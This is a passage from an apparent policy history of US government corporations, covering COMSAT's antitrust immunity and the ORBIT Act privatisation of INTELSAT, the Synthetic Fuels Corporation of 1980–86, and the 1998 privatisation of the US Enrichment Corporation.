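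Judge John Keenan dismissed the case in September 1990. In its headquarters agreement with INTELSAT, the United States had promised immunity to "the representatives of the Parties", and Keenan held that this included COMSAT. PanAmSat argued that the phrase meant individual delegates, not a company. The appeals court saw some merit in this argument but rejected it, because INTELSAT's main agreement called for immunity for signatories and it would have been odd to protect governments and individual delegates but not signatories. The court also thought that Congress could not have meant COMSAT to take orders from the government and then face antitrust suits for carrying out its official role.

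The appeals court ruled that COMSAT was immune for what it did as a signatory, including its part in deciding how much competition to allow, but not for what it did as a common carrier selling INTELSAT's service in the United States. Whether COMSAT had acted alone or with others made no difference, since it could also act alone as a signatory. Because a few of the claims seemed to concern COMSAT's business as a carrier, the court allowed PanAmSat to rewrite its complaint around them.

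The new complaint also failed in September 1996, when Keenan ruled for COMSAT without a trial because PanAmSat had too little evidence. PanAmSat appealed only over the boycott resolution and lost in the Second Circuit's *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Comsat Corporation* (1997). The court ruled that PanAmSat could not use the resolution as evidence or demand COMSAT's and INTELSAT's records about it, and after eight years no court had decided whether the resolution was an illegal boycott.

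The court's concern about government orders was reasonable, but the immunity covered everything COMSAT did in its official role as signatory, whether or not the government had ordered it. A competitor harmed by one of COMSAT's votes in INTELSAT could not sue for damages and had to hope that the agencies would give COMSAT different instructions. Congress later narrowed this immunity through the U.S. Code's *Signatory role* provision, which protected COMSAT only when it followed a written instruction.

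### What competition changed

GAO published two reports on the satellite market in 1996. Neither included much about prices, because there were hardly any usable figures on prices and costs. The October report relied instead on how many companies offered each service and how easily others could enter the market.

INTELSAT's main competitor in telephone service was fibre-optic cable, which reached 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 in 1996. Cable was cheap on busy routes and avoided the echo and delay of satellite calls. COMSAT put its share of the international telephone market at about 34 per cent in 1987–88 and about 25 per cent in 1996. INTELSAT's telephone business kept growing over this period, but more slowly than the market. The bar on the telephone network had protected INTELSAT only from other satellites, which were a weaker threat than cable.

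The bar also had effects that outlasted it. PanAmSat and the others had built their businesses around television and private networks, and many of COMSAT's telephone customers had signed long contracts. PanAmSat asked the FCC to let those customers leave their contracts once the bar ended. COMSAT replied that the customers could have chosen PanAmSat when the contracts were renegotiated in 1993 and 1994. But separate systems still faced limits on telephone traffic then, so the customers had less choice than COMSAT suggested.

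Satellites competed more directly in television, where the FCC had imposed few restrictions. The Brattle Group, an economic consultancy, found that INTELSAT's share of transoceanic television to and from the United States fell from 80 per cent in 1993 to just under 50 per cent in 1996. GAO cautioned that this measured only the capacity in use, and INTELSAT probably had much more to spare. Its system had about 1,300 transponders, the units that relay signals, while PanAmSat had almost 200. Broadcasters who needed an overseas link at short notice therefore still tended to use INTELSAT.

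The limited evidence on prices suggests that ownership mattered as much as the number of competitors. GAO's July 1996 report, *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations*, cites an analysis that found signatories generally charged large markups on INTELSAT's services. Several users told GAO that television links cost far more in Europe than in most other places, although Europe had many satellite systems. Governments or dominant telephone companies owned many of those systems, and these owners often held stakes in INTELSAT too.

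Foreign governments were the largest remaining obstacle. In 71 per cent of INTELSAT's member countries, the signatory was also the regulator that decided which satellite companies could operate there, and in another 14 per cent the two were related. Satellite companies told GAO that some countries charged very high fees, refused access to the telephone network or to radio frequencies, or licensed ground stations only if they used INTELSAT. COMSAT acknowledged that every newcomer had trouble entering foreign markets, but doubted that the signatories' financial interests were a major cause.

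The United States could not change this by altering its own rules, so it turned to trade negotiations. In 1997 most of the world's major trading nations promised to end their telecommunications monopolies and let competitors enter. In return, the FCC (1997) set up a procedure for foreign satellite companies to serve American customers.

### Did competition strand poor countries?

Defenders of a single system feared that competitors would take the profitable routes and leave INTELSAT with the rest. *The Great Satellite Shootout*, a 1985 article in the policy magazine *Regulation*, lists equal prices for heavy and light users among the original reasons for a single system, since they would help developing countries. Busy routes would in effect help pay for quiet ones. If INTELSAT lost the busy routes, it would have to raise prices on the quiet ones or run them at a loss. By 1996 its prices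 were no longer quite equal, because customers who bought more capacity or signed longer contracts paid less.

INTELSAT did not shrink after competitors arrived. According to the OECD, it had 135 member countries in 1995, and about 220 countries, territories and other bodies used its system. Latin America was among PanAmSat's first markets, so PanAmSat did not serve only rich countries.

A Treasury official told GAO that no private company had ever refused to serve a country, rich or poor. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because countries that admitted only INTELSAT had never given private companies a chance to refuse, and a company can offer service at a price few people can afford.

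Poor countries also gained less from competition. They had kept their service, but many still had only one supplier. GAO found only two private systems offering regional television in Africa, compared with nine in Asia. The Justice Department concluded that INTELSAT still had market power in telephone service on routes that neither fibre-optic cables nor private satellites served well.

The years before 1997 were only a partial test of competition, because separate satellite systems could not yet compete freely for telephone calls. But cables could, and they had already taken much of the traffic on the busiest routes, as defenders of a single system had feared. INTELSAT survived and went on serving poor countries. Many of those countries' governments still did not trust private companies to replace it, and when INTELSAT's members began to discuss privatisation, nearly all wanted some intergovernmental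 body to remain and guarantee service.

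## The ORBIT Act and the privatisation of COMSAT and INTELSAT

INTELSAT's members began discussing privatisation in 1995. By the spring of 1998 they had agreed only to move five satellites to a new company, New Skies, which INTELSAT and its members would own. PanAmSat and other private operators wanted faster and more complete change, and Congress took up their cause. The House Committee on Commerce's *Communications Satellite Competition and Privatization Act of 1998* (1998), a report on a bill of the same name, sets out the case for forcing INTELSAT to change.

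### The problem in 1998

INTELSAT competed with private companies, but as a treaty organisation it was exempt from tax and immune from antitrust suits. It also had an advantage in getting orbital positions. The FCC reviewed private companies' requests before passing them to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that handles them, but forwarded INTELSAT's automatically.

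Private companies also still faced resistance from foreign signatories. The president of Columbia Communications told the committee that the Defense Department had tried to use Columbia's service at an American air base in the Azores, but that Portugal's signatory, Marconi, had insisted on INTELSAT.

American customers also had to buy INTELSAT capacity through COMSAT, which, the FCC told the committee, added an average of 68 per cent to INTELSAT's prices. More than 85 countries already allowed direct access, which let customers buy from INTELSAT themselves. The committee expected direct access to save American consumers $1.5 billion and privatisation to save them another $1.4 billion. Both estimates came from the Satellite Users' Coalition, whose members presumably stood to gain from lower prices.

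### From the House bill to the ORBIT Act

The House passed the bill on 6 May 1998 by 403 votes to 16 (Wong 1998, *2001*). Senator Conrad Burns of Montana introduced a rival bill, but that Congress ended without enacting either bill. Burns tried again in 1999. In March 2000 Congress passed the Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act, or ORBIT Act.

| Subject | House bill of 1998 | ORBIT Act of 2000 |
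|---|---|---|
| INTELSAT's deadline to privatise | 1 January 2002 | 1 April 2001 |
| Deadline to offer shares to the public | 1 January 2001 | 1 October 2001, later extended |
| New services before privatisation | Allowed while the FCC found enough progress each year | Banned |
| Unused orbital positions | INTELSAT had to give them up | No such rule |
| Direct access | To buy capacity from 2000 and to invest from 2002 | To buy capacity, immediately |
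| COMSAT's existing contracts | Customers could renegotiate from 2000 | Remained in force |

The change on contracts helped COMSAT most. The House committee had wanted to give customers one "fresh look" at contracts they had signed when COMSAT was the only seller. Some members worried that this would take COMSAT's property without compensation, which the Constitution forbids. The committee replied that courts rarely treated economic regulation as a taking, and that Congress had reserved the right to amend the 1962 Act, so COMSAT had known from the start that it might lose its privileges. The ORBIT Act avoided the dispute by leaving existing contracts alone.

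### Pressure through the American market

Congress could not order INTELSAT, a treaty organisation with 142 members, to privatise. COMSAT's investment share had fallen to 18 per cent, too little for the government to get its way by telling COMSAT how to vote. The House committee concluded that the "only significant leverage" was access to the American market, the richest in the world for satellite services. It rejected, by 37 votes to 8, an amendment that would instead have pressured foreign telephone companies by cutting what American carriers paid them to complete calls.

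The ORBIT Act used the FCC's licensing power. INTELSAT's successor would need American licences, and companies in the United States would need permission to use its satellites. The FCC had to judge these applications against several conditions:

- The successor had to be an ordinary company, without INTELSAT's immunities or its easier access to orbital positions, in a country with effective competition law.
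- No intergovernmental organisation could own any part of it.
- It had to offer shares to the public, so that the former signatories' ownership fell substantially.
- Most of its directors had to be independent of the former signatories.

If INTELSAT failed the test, the FCC had to restrict or refuse its services in the United States, except for ordinary telephone calls and occasional television links. The Act exempted services that the government needed for national security, law enforcement or public safety. Until INTELSAT met the conditions, it also could not offer additional services such as direct-to-home television, and the United States had to oppose its requests for orbital positions for those services.

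Mechanick (2003), in *Shark Attack in Space*, called the ORBIT Act "one of the strangest pieces of legislation ever enacted". The Act also risked a trade dispute. According to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), the European Commission warned in August 2000 that the European Union might file a complaint if the United States used the Act against European interests. No dispute followed, because INTELSAT privatised in a way the FCC accepted.

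The Act was only one reason INTELSAT privatised. INTELSAT had announced in 1999 that it would privatise, partly because its managers thought an intergovernmental body made decisions too slowly to compete. The House vote of 1998 may have hurried that decision, and the Act then set conditions on how INTELSAT carried it out. The Act probably did less to open foreign markets. Most of the five satellite companies and six scholars and lawyers GAO interviewed thought access had improved, but they generally credited trade agreements and the privatisation of national telephone companies. Only one company said the Act had helped.

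### Direct access

The FCC had first allowed direct access in 1999, and the ORBIT Act made it a legal right. A direct customer paid INTELSAT the same price as a signatory, plus a surcharge of 5.58 per cent to COMSAT. For capacity that INTELSAT priced at $100, the two routes compared as follows:

Through COMSAT, at its average mark-up: $100 × 1.68 = $168.00

Direct from INTELSAT: $100 × 1.0558 = $105.58

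The true saving was probably smaller, since direct customers had to replace any services that COMSAT had included in its price.

Few customers could use their new right to buy capacity directly from INTELSAT, because COMSAT already held most of it. The FCC's *Availability of INTELSAT Space Segment Capacity to Users and Service Providers* (2000) counted 257 units of capacity available from the United States, each of 36 megahertz. COMSAT had contracted for or reserved 153 of them, and direct customers had 10. Another 64 were free but scattered in small pieces across thirteen satellites, and 85 per cent of the transponders had less than 6 megahertz free.

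The FCC concluded that customers did not have enough opportunity to buy directly from INTELSAT. Sprint, WorldCom and others wanted the FCC to make COMSAT give up some of its capacity. COMSAT replied that it was using nearly all of it to serve customers, and that the Act ruled out some of the remedies its rivals wanted. The FCC told both sides to negotiate in good faith and said it would consider stronger action if the negotiations failed. The "fresh look" in the House bill would probably have done more, because customers who left COMSAT could have freed some of the capacity it held for them.

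### The end of COMSAT's charter

The ORBIT Act dismantled COMSAT's charter in stages. On the day it took effect, it ended the sections of the 1962 Act that governed the company's board and shares. This abolished the three presidential directorships, the carriers' right to elect directors, and all limits on share ownership. COMSAT no longer needed the FCC's permission to borrow money or issue shares. It also lost its broad immunity as a signatory, but only for future actions.

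The President's power to supervise COMSAT's foreign dealings lasted longer than the presidential directors. That power, COMSAT's duty to report to Congress, and the Attorney General's special power to take COMSAT to court ended only when the FCC ruled that INTELSAT's privatisation met the Act's conditions. While INTELSAT was still an international body, the government had a reason to direct COMSAT's votes there, but Congress evidently saw no such reason to keep the presidential directors.

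### Lockheed Martin buys COMSAT and closes it

Lockheed Martin, an aerospace and defence company, agreed in 1998 to buy COMSAT, but the ownership limits forced it to do so in two steps. It qualified as a carrier to avoid the 10 per cent limit on ordinary shareholders, then bought 49 per cent in September 1999. It could buy the rest only after the ORBIT Act removed the limits. According to the FCC's *Applications for Assignment of Earth Station and Wireless Licenses* (2002), the agency approved the takeover on 31 July 2000 and the companies completed it on 3 August. The government received nothing from the sale because it owned no shares in COMSAT, whereas it had been paid when it sold its uranium enrichment company in 1998.

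The House committee had expected competition to help COMSAT, and pointed to AT&T, whose revenue had grown since 1984 even as its share of the long-distance market fell from over 90 per cent to about 50. But on 7 December 2001, sixteen months after it finished buying COMSAT, Lockheed Martin announced that it would leave the telecommunications business and break up the division that contained COMSAT.

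COMARA's *The World Since COMSAT*, written for the company's former staff, describes what happened to COMSAT's parts. Intelsat, INTELSAT's privatised successor, bought COMSAT World Systems, the business that had sold INTELSAT's capacity to Americans. The laboratories went to the satellite company Viasat. The mobile business passed through several owners, and in 2016 one of them, Satcom Direct, revived the COMSAT name for the part it had bought.

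### Why COMSAT declined

The historian David Whalen's explanation combines changes in government policy with weak enterprise inside the company. Whalen (2014), in *Epilog*, describes COMSAT as a company that put engineering first, although it also had to make money. Its finances give some support to the charge of weak enterprise. Wong reports that in 1996 COMSAT made a profit of just under $9 million on revenues of more than $500 million, a margin of less than 2 per cent. That is a poor result for the only American seller of INTELSAT's services, though one year may not be representative.

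Another view is that COMSAT had done its job. According to the House Committee on Commerce, people believed in 1962 that no individual company could bear the risk of building a worldwide system. GAO's *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry* (2005) adds that a single system seemed the most efficient way to reach the whole world. By 2000 INTELSAT served more than 99 per cent of the world's population and private companies were building systems with their own money, so the original reasons for COMSAT's privileges had largely disappeared.

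This explains why Congress ended the privileges, but not why the company failed to survive without them. COMSAT had decades, skilled engineers and plenty of capital to build other businesses, yet it still depended heavily on reselling INTELSAT's capacity at a margin the law had protected. When policy changed, it had too little other business to rely on, so Whalen's two causes reinforced each other. Lockheed Martin's decision also came during a slump in telecommunications, and a more patient owner might have kept the company together.

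### Intelsat as a private company

INTELSAT transferred its satellites to Intelsat, Ltd., a Bermuda company, on 18 July 2001. The transfer came three and a half months after the ORBIT Act's deadline, but the FCC had already found the plan acceptable and let the company operate. The signatories received shares in proportion to their investment. COMSAT, by then a subsidiary of Lockheed Martin, received the largest holding, 21.8 per cent.

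The public share offering took much longer. Congress and the FCC repeatedly extended the deadline. In December 2003 the FCC warned that it would revoke Intelsat's authority to serve the United States if the company missed the deadline. Intelsat registered an offering in March 2004 but withdrew it in May, after Congress granted another extension. The former signatories owned 86.1 per cent of the company in July 2001 and still owned 76.6 per cent in May 2004.

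Congress then amended the Act so that Intelsat could skip the offering if former signatories no longer held a majority of the company. Four private equity firms bought out the shareholders in January 2005. According to SpaceNews (2005), the FCC ruled that April that Intelsat had met all the conditions and could offer direct-to-home television and other services that the Act had barred. The ban on new services had lasted five years, but the FCC never used its stronger power to shut Intelsat out of the American market. Shutting Intelsat out would have hurt its American customers too, which may be why Congress and the FCC preferred to extend the deadline.

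Intelsat no longer had signatories, but it did not become the publicly traded company that Congress had first required. In 2006 it bought PanAmSat, the rival that had done most to challenge it. After years of private-equity ownership and heavy borrowing, Intelsat and 33 subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy protection on 13 May 2020.

Intelsat came out of bankruptcy in 2022, and in 2024 SES, a Luxembourg satellite company, agreed to buy it for $3.1 billion. The FCC approved the purchase on 11 July 2025, partly because the combined company could compete better with low-orbit systems such as Starlink (*Applications of SES S.A. and Intelsat S.A*, 2025). The sale closed on 17 July, according to Gibson Dunn (2025), the law firm that advised SES.

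### The public obligation that survived

When INTELSAT's members transferred its satellites to a private company, Intelsat, they kept a small intergovernmental organisation, ITSO, to make sure the company went on serving the whole world. Intelsat accepted three "core principles": to maintain global coverage and connections, to serve "lifeline" customers who depended on its satellites, and to give all users access without discrimination. The lifeline promise now has little practical effect because the last lifeline contracts expired in 2019.

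ITSO supervises Intelsat under a contract, the Public Services Agreement, and the two settle disputes by arbitration. The contract also requires Intelsat to fund ITSO, so ITSO depends financially on the company it supervises. When SES bought Intelsat, ITSO asked for a better funding arrangement, but the FCC replied that the purchase did not change the existing one.

The FCC can put more pressure on Intelsat than ITSO can. Its licences for certain Intelsat satellites require the company to remain a party to the Public Services Agreement, and any successor must accept the same duties. The company could also lose the radio frequencies it inherited from INTELSAT. If it gives up, misuses or loses access to them, they may go to other operators that sign a public services agreement (ITSO, 2026).

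*FCC Approval Granted for SES Acquisition of Intelsat* (Masambu, 2025), a letter from ITSO's outgoing head to its member governments, assured them that the organisation's oversight would remain intact under SES. Some members still wanted more certainty. At a meeting in Washington in the autumn of 2026, they debated how to preserve the public service obligations after the sale, according to Télé Satellite et Numérique's *ITSO : la France défend la couverture satellitaire de l'outre-mer*. France was worried about whether the Intelsat 18 satellite would continue to serve its overseas territories after December 2026.

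## The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, 1980 to 1986

COMSAT raised its capital from private investors and ran a business. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created in 1980, was instead a federal body with no private shareholders. It was to support, with public money, plants that private companies would build and own. The plants would make synthetic fuels, or "synfuels", substitutes for oil and natural gas made from coal, oil shale, tar sands or peat. Congress gave the corporation until 1992 to make awards but closed it in 1986.

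### Why Congress wanted a corporation

In September 1975, President Ford had proposed a similar body, the Energy Independence Authority, which would have had $100 billion to finance energy projects, $25 billion of it from the Treasury and the rest borrowed outside the federal budget. Breetz (2013), in *Fueled by Crisis*, a history of American alternative fuel policy, traces the plan to Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, who pushed it past the objections of Ford's economic advisers. The bill never got out of committee. Liberals in Congress called it a handout to big business, and conservatives disliked its size and its freedom from oversight. By then the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74 was over and the queues at petrol stations had gone.

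The next oil shock changed the politics of synthetic fuels. Strikes during the Iranian revolution stopped the country's oil exports in December 1978. World supply in early 1979 was only about 5 per cent below normal, but panic buying brought back the queues, and by summer truckers had gone on strike and there was some violence. Congress and the White House began to outbid each other on synthetic fuels: a House committee proposed $2 billion, the full House raised this to $3 billion, and the Senate considered $5 billion. On 15 July President Carter proposed a corporation with $88 billion.

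That figure seems to have come from a forecast of tax revenue. Carter wanted a windfall tax on oil companies, and his staff expected the tax to supply $83 billion and bonds $5 billion. They did most of the technical and economic analysis after he had announced the plan. Congress's researchers had already concluded that even large subsidies would produce no more than 200,000 barrels a day by 1990. Oil companies, environmental groups and much of the coal industry opposed such a large programme. Breetz argues that it resulted from politicians competing to look decisive, not from lobbying.

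The Energy Department could have run the programme, and its secretary, James Schlesinger, would have preferred a smaller research effort there. But the department was unpopular, and Carter's domestic policy adviser, Stuart Eizenstat, wrote in May 1979 that "no one will believe we're serious" if it was in charge. Breetz could not establish every reason for choosing a separate body, but the department's unpopularity had little to do with how a corporation would work. In 1962, by contrast, Congress had argued at length about who should own the satellites.

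In November 1979 the Senate rejected a smaller programme of $3.9 billion by 57 votes to 37. The next day it passed the larger one by 65 to 19, after its sponsors had won over doubters with $13 billion for solar power, biomass and other programmes. Carter signed the *Energy Security Act* on 30 June 1980.

### The corporation's powers and limits

The Act set a national target of 500,000 barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Support of up to $88 billion would come in two stages. The corporation could commit up to $20 billion at first, and Congress would consider the other $68 billion after approving a detailed strategy. Part of the first $20 billion went to the Energy Department for projects it had already begun. The corporation had about $14.9 billion by mid-1982, according to a briefing for Congress, *Synthetic Fuels Corporation and National Synfuels Policy* (Rothberg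 1983).

The President appointed all seven directors, with the Senate's consent, and no more than four could belong to one party. After the initial staggered terms, directors served for seven years, and the President could remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. Federal employment law did not apply to the staff. The board could propose paying its officers more than a Cabinet secretary, and the proposal took effect after thirty days unless the President objected. GAO noted that the corporation was also exempt from most laws governing federal departments, including those on purchasing. Its payments to companies did not count in the budget totals, but the Treasury's transfers to it did.

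Congress did keep some checks. The corporation had an inspector general, and its board had to meet in public unless it had a listed reason not to. Directors had to disclose their finances and could not vote on matters where they had a financial interest, unless the other directors judged the interest trivial. No single project or company could receive more than 15 per cent of the corporation's total authority.

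GAO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's Management of Demonstration Projects Would Be Limited* (1981) explained that the corporation could take part in management decisions but could have no direct role in building or running a demonstration plant. It therefore had to influence projects mainly through the terms of its financial help. Under the Act, it was to prefer price guarantees, purchase agreements and loan guarantees, and it could lend money or join a venture itself only if these would not be enough.

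### How a price guarantee worked

A price guarantee protected a plant's owner against cheap oil. The corporation promised the owner a certain price for each barrel and made up the difference if the market price was lower:

Payment per barrel = guaranteed price − market price

Suppose the corporation guaranteed $40 a barrel to a plant making 5,000 barrels a day, or 1.825 million barrels a year. Every contract had to state the most the corporation could pay, which in this example is $120 million.

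| Market price per barrel | Payment per barrel | Payment per year | Time until the $120 million runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | $0 | $0 | Never |
| $35 | $5 | $9.1 million | 13.2 years |
| $25 | $15 | $27.4 million | 4.4 years |
| $15 | $25 | $45.6 million | 2.6 years |

The public therefore paid most when oil was cheap and the country least needed the fuel. The limit bounded the public's loss, but it also made the owner's protection run out soonest when prices were lowest. The corporation paid nothing if the plant never produced fuel.

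A loan guarantee put the government at greater risk. If the owners stopped repaying their loan, the government had to repay the lenders, whether or not the plant had sold any fuel.

### The projects

The corporation started slowly. Its board first met in October 1981, more than a year after Carter signed the Act, and did not have all seven members until August 1982. The chairman was Edward Noble, a Reagan appointee. More than 90 groups applied in the first three rounds, and the corporation turned most of them down because their projects were too weak or not ready.

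By February 1982 the board itself thought the production targets would be hard to meet. It decided to support a range of technologies and leave private companies to copy the ones that worked. Rothberg thought even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major accomplishment, though that was at most 12 per cent of the target.

Hans Landsberg, of the research institute Resources for the Future, explained in *The Death of Synfuels* why the target was out of reach. A plant making 50,000 barrels a day would cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, and nobody had built one. The country would have needed ten within seven years, all using untested technology, at a total cost of $35 billion to $45 billion.

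Oil prices began to fall in mid-1982, and companies abandoned their projects. The Energy Bar Association's *Report of The Committee On Synthetic Fuels* (1984) attributed the loss of interest during 1983 to cheaper crude oil and plentiful energy. Nearly four years after its creation, the corporation had financed only two projects, according to Time's *The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is mired in mismanagement* (1984). These projects, the Cool Water plant in California and a Dow plant in Louisiana, together accounted for $740 million, about 5 per cent of the money available.

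The Energy Department had arranged support for two other large plants before the corporation was ready.

| Plant | Product | Public support | Position in early 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool Water, California | Gas from coal, burned to make electricity | $120 million price guarantee from the corporation | Running since 1984 |
| Dow, Louisiana | Gas from coal | $620 million price guarantee from the corporation | Under construction |
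| Unocal, Colorado | Oil from shale | $400 million price guarantee from the Energy Department | Not working, for technical reasons |
| Great Plains, North Dakota | Gas from coal | $1.5 billion loan guarantee from the Energy Department | Running, but its owners had defaulted |

*Synfuels*, an article in the magazine Resources, gives the planned output of the department's two plants as the equivalent of 22,000 barrels of oil a day for Great Plains and 10,000 barrels a day for Unocal. Even at full capacity, they would have reached only 6.4 per cent of the 1987 target, and the corporation could not take credit for starting either one.

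Great Plains also caused the programme's largest loss. The owners wanted more help, and the corporation planned to give them price guarantees, but the plan collapsed when the Energy Department refused to renegotiate its loan guarantee. The owners abandoned the plant in 1985, leaving the department with a plant whose gas cost too much to compete. The loss fell on the department that Carter's advisers had wanted to bypass, because it had guaranteed the loan. A price guarantee would have cost the public nothing if the owners had closed the plant.

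### The board loses its quorum

The corporation's first president, Victor Schroeder, resigned from that post in August 1983. Time reported allegations against him, including that he had charged the corporation $25,000 for interest on his home. Victor Thompson, another director, replaced him and served for two months. Days after Thompson took the job, the Securities and Exchange Commission accused a bank holding company he had recently headed of under-reporting its expected losses. Thompson had not told the other directors about the investigation.

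Thompson had also tried to sell stock in the company to a Texas oilman who was asking the corporation to subsidise two tar-sands projects. The Act's conflict-of-interest rule barred directors from voting on matters in which they had a financial stake, but it did not cover private business between directors and applicants. Thompson resigned in the spring of 1984, and the corporation asked the Justice Department to look into criminal charges. GAO later published *Procedures Need Strengthening in the U.S. Synthetic Fuels Corporation's Conflict of Interest* (1984).

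Thompson's departure left the board without the four members it needed for a quorum, and the corporation's work stopped. COMSAT had coped with vacancies in the seats the President filled because shareholders elected most of its board, but the Synthetic Fuels Corporation had only presidential appointees. Congress had protected its directors from dismissal by the President but had not guarded against delays in replacing them.

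Congress was also losing patience with the corporation's secrecy. *Synthetic Fuels Corporation* (1984) records two days of hearings in which a House committee questioned ten of the corporation's representatives about their reluctance to share information. The corporation had withheld material about a North Carolina peat project from one of the committee's subcommittees, then given it to a public interest group. Representative Howard Wolpe of Michigan called the corporation "a fiscal Frankenstein" that neither Congress nor the executive could control. He gathered 188 signatures in the House for a bill to stop it from spending more money until Congress had decided what the corporation should do.

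Wolpe overstated the problem, because Congress could still take away the corporation's money even though it could not easily supervise it from day to day. In July 1984 GAO advised in *The Synthetic Fuels Corporation* that a plan to give Union Oil (later Unocal) another $2.7 billion would exceed the Act's limit on assistance. Later that year Congress cut the corporation's authority by nearly half and removed the production target.

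### Closure and the charge of waste

Reagan signed a bill in December 1985 to abolish the corporation. Congress cancelled the money the corporation had not committed and gave $400 million to the Energy Department for cleaner ways of burning coal. The *Synthetic Fuels Corporation Act of 1985*, as published by Justia, took effect on 7 April 1986 and barred any new awards or changes to existing ones. The Treasury took over the contracts that were still in force.

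Critics often cite the corporation as an example of government waste. Energy Secretary Donald Hodel said in 1984 that drilling for oil in the United States would produce much more fuel for the same $15 billion. The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market group, compares enthusiasm for synthetic fuels with later enthusiasm for solar panels and electric cars, and says the corporation had "pumped $1 billion" into its projects by 1986.

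The $1 billion must consist largely of promises. It includes the guarantee for the Dow plant, which was the largest, but the plant was still under construction in early 1986 and could not yet have received any payments for its output. Hodel's comparison also assumed that the corporation would spend everything it had, which it never came close to doing. The amount at risk was small compared with the $88 billion that Congress had planned.

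The corporation's caution helped limit both the cost of the programme and what anyone learned from it. Landsberg complained that its managers behaved like investment bankers, judging applicants by their creditworthiness when they should have been managing innovation. He thought Congress had made this worse by setting a production target, because the main product of such a programme should have been information. By that standard Cool Water was a success, though one working plant was a modest result for almost six years of effort. The plant made gas from coal and burned it for electricity in an environmentally acceptable way, with a guarantee worth a little under half its cost.

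Landsberg thought that abolishing the corporation might be unwise, because its failure had given the whole technology a bad name just as people were learning from the first plants. Diaz Anadon and Nemet, in *The US Synthetic Fuels Corporation*, also treat the damage done by "perceived failures" as a separate subject. Landsberg's argument is a better defence of the corporation than its output, but it does not excuse the board's conduct, which did much to create the perception of failure.

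Congress took a far less ambitious approach in 2022, when it authorised the Foundation for Energy Security and Innovation in the CHIPS and Science Act. The foundation is a nonprofit that raises private money to help the Energy Department bring new technologies to market. The department named its first board in 2024. Because the foundation has no production target and no multibillion-dollar fund for guarantees, its failure would cost taxpayers little, but it could not underwrite a plant on the scale of Great Plains.

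## The United States Enrichment Corporation, from 1992 to its successor today

Congress created the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) in 1992. It started with two working plants, long-term customers and large profits, whereas the Synthetic Fuels Corporation had money to give out but no business of its own. The government sold USEC to private shareholders in 1998 but still relied on it to carry out an agreement that took uranium out of Russian nuclear weapons. USEC went bankrupt in 2014 and re-emerged as Centrus Energy.

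Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for ordinary reactors and to over 90 per cent for weapons. The industry measures the effort in separative work units, or SWU. A power company usually supplies its own natural uranium and pays for the SWU needed to enrich it. A plant that makes reactor fuel can make weapons material by carrying the same process further, and more than half of the work needed to reach weapons grade is done by the time the uranium reaches reactor grade.

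USEC rented its plants, at Paducah in Kentucky and near Portsmouth in Ohio, from the Energy Department. The government had built them in the 1950s to supply weapons and switched them to reactor fuel in the 1960s. They used gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through a long series of filters that the lighter uranium-235 gets through more easily. Electricity made up more than half of USEC's production costs. Its European rivals used centrifuges, rapidly spinning cylinders that need far less power.

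### From government corporation to share offering

The Energy Policy Act of 1992 moved enrichment from the Energy Department to USEC, a wholly owned government corporation with directors appointed by the President. USEC met Truman's 1948 test for such bodies more easily than most because it sold a service and covered its costs. In fiscal year 1995 it made a gross profit of $522.6 million on revenue of about $1.6 billion, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000).

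Congress meant government ownership to be temporary and told USEC to plan its own sale. The USEC Privatization Act of 1996 then required the sale to provide for the company's long-term viability, keep both plants running, and maintain a reliable domestic industry from mining to enrichment. The Treasury was to seek the highest price only as far as these aims allowed.

The government gave USEC substantial benefits to make it worth buying. GAO's list includes a nominal rent, electricity at less than 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, 73 million pounds of uranium, and customer contracts worth $7.4 billion through 2009. USEC also received the rights to AVLIS, a laser enrichment process on which the Energy Department had spent more than $1.7 billion. The government remained responsible for nearly all the cost of cleaning up the plants.

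USEC's advisers looked for a corporate buyer and prepared a share offering at the same time. They sent information to more than 50 companies and received two firm bids. The better one, for $1.9 billion, came from a group that included the Carlyle investment firm and Lockheed Martin, which later bought COMSAT. At a hearing published as the House Committee on Commerce's *Privatization of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (2000), Treasury Under Secretary Gary Gensler explained why the government preferred to sell shares.

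| | Carlyle bid | Share offering |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | $1.2 billion, plus $355 million in preferred stock | $500 million |
| Credit rating | BBB (expected) | BBB+ |
| Net job losses in two years | About 1,400 | About 500, plus normal attrition |
| Expected net proceeds | About $40 million lower | About $40 million higher |
| Money held back against later claims | $100 million for up to six years | None |

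Accounts of the board's vote differ. Gensler testified that the directors voted unanimously for the share offering on 11 June 1998. Richard Miller, a policy analyst for the plant workers' union, told the same hearing that they approved it on 22 July by three votes to one, with one abstention. The Nation's *Insider Enrichment* also reports a vote of three to one but dates it to June. The board may have voted twice. By July, one director was complaining that the board could not get a briefing on national security.

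On 28 July USEC sold 100 million shares at $14.25 each. It also borrowed $500 million and paid that to the government:

$1.4 billion from shares + $0.5 billion borrowed ≈ $1.9 billion

The second part of the price was a debt that the new company had to repay. The Treasury also kept about $1.2 billion in cash from USEC's accounts. The proceeds were about $800 million more than the government had estimated. GAO attributed this partly to Congress having put the Treasury Secretary in charge of the price. Estimates had varied widely, however. In 1997 the administration expected $1.6 billion, while GAO's best case was $3.5 billion (Government Executive, 1997).

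### What the managers stood to gain

USEC's managers had a personal interest in how the government sold the company. A corporate buyer might have replaced them, while a share offering would leave them in charge of a company that could pay private-sector salaries. Miller testified that William Timbers, the chief executive, earned $325,000 under government ownership. In February 1999 the private company's board set his base pay at $600,000, with a bonus of $617,625 and shares worth about $900,000 a year later. He would also receive three years' pay and benefits if the company dismissed him.

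The Treasury had foreseen part of this problem. It barred pay rises for executives for 180 days after the sale, kept the old directors off the new board, and allowed only one manager to join it. But the pay freeze ended in January 1999, and Timbers got his rise the next month. None of these rules limited his influence over the choice of sale.

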